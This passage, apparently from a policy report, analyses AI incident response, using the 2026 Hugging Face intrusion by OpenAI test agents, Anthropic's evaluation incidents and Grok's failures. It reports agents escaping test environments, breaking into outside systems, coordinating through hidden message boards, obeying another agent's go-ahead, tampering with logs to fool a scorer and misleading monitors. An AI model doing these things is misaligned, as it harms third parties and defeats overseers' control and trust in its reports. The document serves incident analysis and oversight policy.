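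How much ownership matters also depends on how the agency uses the product. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, where the authorities could demand it. This is a good reason to ban the app from government devices, however well the model performs. An agency that downloads R1 and runs it on its own isolated computers sends DeepSeek nothing, and DeepSeek can't change that copy. The remaining danger is any harmful behavior the model learned in training. The agency can test for this, but it may miss behavior that only a rare input triggers.

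Rules about ownership also become harder to apply when companies build on each other's models. An American company can retrain R1 and sell the result, and an agency that checks only the seller's nationality could buy it without learning where it came from. The retrained model may keep R1's biases, as CrowdStrike's test of the distilled model suggests. Agencies should require sellers to disclose which models they started from and whose outputs they used for training.

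For ordinary work, agencies can reduce how much they need to know about a supplier's intentions by running a fixed copy of the AI system on their own servers, limiting what it can access, and testing each replacement before switching. These precautions work better for summarizing public comments than for a weapon, where one hidden failure could kill someone. For weapons, it makes sense to exclude a supplier that a hostile government can command, even without evidence that the supplier has done anything wrong. The agency should say that it excluded the supplier because of that government's power over it, so that nobody takes the exclusion as proof of sabotage.

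## Incident response: what to do before and after the cause is known

When an AI system is already causing harm, the people in charge have to act within hours, usually before anyone knows the cause. Security teams divide incident response into stages. In the case of the leaked order page, the retailer could do much of the work at each stage without knowing anyone's intent.

| Stage | What the retailer can do without knowing the cause | What intent can change |
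| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Notice that one visitor is opening thousands of orders | Someone who wants to stay hidden may avoid the usual alarms |
| Contain | Take the page offline | A saboteur may have left other openings, so the search has to go wider |
| Preserve evidence | Save the page, the prompt, the server logs and the assistant's version number | A saboteur may alter any records within reach |
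| Notify | Tell customers what leaked | The police and the developer's other customers may also need a warning |
| Find the cause | Run the same request again many times | Intent is one of the possible findings |
| Repair | Add the login | The developer may have to remove doctored data or an employee |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, completed many of these stages in July 2026 without knowing who had attacked it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know which model the agents ran on, but it had already closed the flaws that let them in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. These steps made sense whether a criminal gang, a foreign state or a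 badly supervised experiment was behind the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute also responded to its own incident that month before it fully understood what had happened. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, the institute worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted. The researchers were still unsure at what point the agent had understood that its actions were real.

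Hugging Face's responders did run into one problem involving their own intent. When they tried to use commercial language models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

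The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had missed several chances to stop them. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw signs of trouble in late May, when agents were using a shared software repository as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the later response did not know about the message board. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. According to OpenAI, responders traced the scan to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

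On July 4 the agents used the repository so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access, took the repository offline, blocked the known flaws and removed a shared credential. It restarted the tests on July 7. The next day, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to the agents until July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files.

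The July 5 repair addressed only part of the problem, a break-in to a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, so they still had a reason to look for another way out after OpenAI closed the known ones. A team that had recognized this functional intent would have expected a second attempt. It could have removed the unsolved tasks or kept the tests paused until the agents had no route to the internet.

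Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, warn that testing whether a defense blocks an attack can't show whether the cause was fixed or the event was only stopped. Investigators also have to check whether anything left behind could cause the problem again. This happened to OpenAI on July 19, when agents running on a different model found key material and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. A thorough cleanup would have prevented this, whatever either group of agents intended.

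OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the June 27 alert as severe, this rule would have stopped the test, because the scan was real. Pausing a test does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so it makes sense to require proof that the activity is harmless before letting it continue.

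### A disputed purpose

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on July 21, it reported that the agents had been trying to get the test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) instead pointed to the agents' interest in the scoring program. OpenAI's account, published the same day as METR's, still called looking up solutions a primary driver. The scoring program never checked how agents had obtained their answers, although many of them believed it did.

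The dispute affects only some of the repairs. A developer worried about stolen answers would store them more securely, while one worried about agents tricking the scorer might change the scoring or explain it to the agents. Both should isolate the test, remove impossible tasks and reward agents for stopping when they can't proceed. OpenAI is already expanding training that rewards agents for stopping in such cases.

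Studying the agents' reasoning led to one fix that studying the damage would probably have missed. One agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

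Intent also matters when investigators decide which records to trust. METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The changes were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless METR worked from different records. Either way, developers should keep a copy of the logs where agents can't reach it, because an agent trying to raise its score has a reason to change them.

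### Finding the cause

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a procedure for investigating AI systems after an incident. Investigators first save whatever will disappear soonest. The contents of the processors' memory may last less than a second, and the full text the model was reading disappears after the request unless someone logs it. Logs and stored documents last longer, and the model's weights and training data are the most stable.

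The victim of an incident often can't get the evidence that best explains it. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the training data and link the behavior to doctored examples with high confidence. The firm has only its logs and documents, which support a medium-confidence account. An outside regulator sees only the outputs, and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, time-stamped record of which model version and settings produced each behavior.

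Their list of root causes includes poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, prompt injection, corrupted reference documents, jailbreaks, gradual changes in a model's behavior, and tampering by or through a supplier. It also includes a "null hypothesis" in which a model works as built and produces a harmful output without any attack. Including this possibility keeps investigators from assuming that an attacker caused every harm.

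In the retailer's case, a wrong diagnosis would lead to a repair that leaves the cause in place:

| Why the login is missing | A repair that addresses the cause | A repair that a wrong diagnosis might suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer doctored the training data | Remove the examples, retrain and check the engineer's other work | Ask for a login in the prompt, which the planted behavior may ignore |
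| An attacker planted an instruction in online documentation | Block the page and stop the assistant from obeying text it finds | Retrain on better sample code |
| The assistant learned the habit from tutorials | Retrain it or add an automatic check | Search for a saboteur |
| The assistant made a one-off slip | Add an automatic check | Retrain the assistant to fix a habit it doesn't have |

The null hypothesis covers both the habit and the slip, although they need different repairs. The list also has no obvious place for the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody attacked OpenAI's model, so the intrusion would have to count as harm without an attack, the same category as the loss of four lines of code. Investigators who have ruled out an attack should still determine whether the failure is a slip, a consistent habit or something the model will pursue by other means. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present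 their procedure as a first scaffold and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations.

### Anthropic's changing remedies

Anthropic's three reports on its own incidents show how much a change of diagnosis affects the repair. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed the attacks mainly to a misconfigured test. By August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as a security failure combined with two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic's September 9 assessment confirmed those faults after the reruns and other experiments on Claude Mythos 5.

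| Remedy | Announced | Needed even if Claude had made an honest mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the tests and notify the victims | July 30 | Yes |
| Monitor tests more closely and check outside partners more strictly | July 30 | Yes |
| Block escape attempts in real time and strengthen the test environments | August 31 | Yes |
| Confirm that each exercise is solvable and state what is off limits | August 31 | Yes |
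| Make it harder for reviewers to dismiss warnings about training tasks that reward cheating | August 31 | No |
| Test new models for biased reasoning and recklessness before release | September 9 | No |
| Make monitors harder to mislead with a model's own reasoning | September 9 | Yes |

Most of the remedies were needed whichever explanation was correct. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet. OpenAI's experience supports this. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real website during a test by Irregular, the partner that had also built Anthropic's tests. In both companies' cases, the real site shared a name with a fictional target.

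The monitor needs repair either way, because a model that sincerely but wrongly says its surroundings are simulated could mislead it just as easily as one making excuses. Anthropic found this weakness only by investigating further, so a deeper search for the cause can reveal problems that have little to do with intent.

Some remedies help under either diagnosis. Anthropic now wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is still a valid instruction if the connection is open by mistake, which would make the old wording false. It also gives a model less basis for arguing that whatever it can reach must be simulated.

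The changes to training and pre-release testing depend on the revised diagnosis, but not entirely. Anthropic had already written in July that Mythos 5 had gone too far and needed more training. It had also begun repairing its training tasks before the incidents, and during a freeze that began in April it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating. But in the July report, Anthropic also expressed "cautious optimism" about the newest model's decision to stop, which later turned out to be mostly luck. If Anthropic had ended its investigation then, it might have fixed the test environment and released further models without testing for either fault.

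Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the explanation of the incidents changed, but the identification of the models that had acted did not. Anthropic could therefore notify the victims in July without waiting for the right explanation. A first report can list the known facts and the steps already taken, and leave the cause open.

Anthropic's first search also missed the fourth incident. The company found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR's review, then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million and found no other incidents as severe.

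### Two explanations for Grok

In 2025, xAI gave different kinds of explanations for two failures of its chatbot, Grok. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt and promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

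In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had left outdated code active for 16 hours. The code included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok answered. The company experimented with the instructions to identify the harmful lines. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

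Each remedy fits its explanation, but the May review rule controlled only who could change a prompt, not what an approved prompt would make Grok do. "Unauthorized" describes the employee's lack of permission, and xAI's statement did not explain the employee's purpose. An automatic test could have helped in both cases. If xAI's software had blocked new instructions until Grok had acceptably answered a fixed set of ordinary and provocative questions, neither a rogue employee nor someone making a careless update could easily have skipped the check.

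### Do reporting rules depend on intent?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns harm, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. One part covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. This part comes close to requiring functional intent, since a monitoring failure that involved no deception by the model would not count.

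The Hugging Face intrusion may not have met this definition. Nobody reported an injury, and the law's threshold for catastrophic property damage is more than $1 billion. The agents did deceive, but their main target was a scoring program, and lawyers could dispute whether that program counts as one of OpenAI's controls. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems. The developer could then file the report before anyone had studied the model's reasoning.

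The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, regardless of intent. These include death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident once it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, and sooner for the gravest cases, but it may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Separate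 rules require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The main public databases don't require intent to list an incident either. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems, and the OECD includes harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. The title of the AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page, which covers the Hugging Face intrusion, names the developer, the victim and the test, but no motive. Some of the database's classifications record intent, which is a sensible place for it because editors can correct a label without removing the incident.

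### Aviation's treatment of honest mistakes

In July, Anthropic described its approach as a "blameless postmortem culture", in which a team looks for causes rather than someone to punish. Aviation has a more demanding version, called just culture. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The EU's 2014 regulation on aviation reporting protects staff from punishment for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts.

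In the United States, a pilot who breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator by reporting it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime or an accident. The aim is to learn about near misses that would otherwise go unreported. A reckless pilot loses this protection even without intending a crash.

AI developers also need to hear about near misses. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records, and the two victims it could initially reach had not noticed the attacks. A company that expected a heavy fine for every such discovery would have less reason to search. But OpenAI attributes its failure to act on the May warnings to weaknesses in how it escalated them, and has not suggested that employees were afraid to speak, so clear rules about whom to tell would have helped more in that case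 than an amnesty.

Just culture mainly protects individuals who make honest mistakes. When a mechanic makes one, the airline still has to repair the aircraft, and the regulator can ground its fleet. An engineer who misjudges an alert and promptly reports the mistake deserves similar protection, but the developer should still have to fix its systems and compensate victims. In July, OpenAI itself decided when to stop and resume its tests, and Hugging Face had no say, although its systems were at risk.

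Aviation also has independent accident investigators with legal powers to obtain evidence. METR instead relied on an invitation from OpenAI, which chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and editing. An investigator with a legal right to see the records wouldn't have to consider whether a candid report would reduce future access.

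It is also harder to recognize recklessness at an AI developer. Investigators can compare a pilot's conduct with detailed procedures, but AI companies are still writing their own. The OpenAI staff who let the June 27 test continue saw what looked like hacking in a test of hacking, so they could plausibly have made an honest misjudgment. The same decision would be much harder to excuse now that the company has published the consequences and set a 30-minute rule. Regulators could make this distinction explicit by protecting people who promptly report a new kind of failure and penalizing companies that conceal one or ignore a documented warning.

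A developer doesn't owe the model this leniency, and may need to retrain it after an honest mistake as well as a reckless act. But punishing the model for candid reasoning could teach it to hide its reasoning, as in the experiments that penalized "bad thoughts". Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some training runs, and added technical safeguards to make this less likely. It also changed the monitor used in training so that it wouldn't reward models for evading it.
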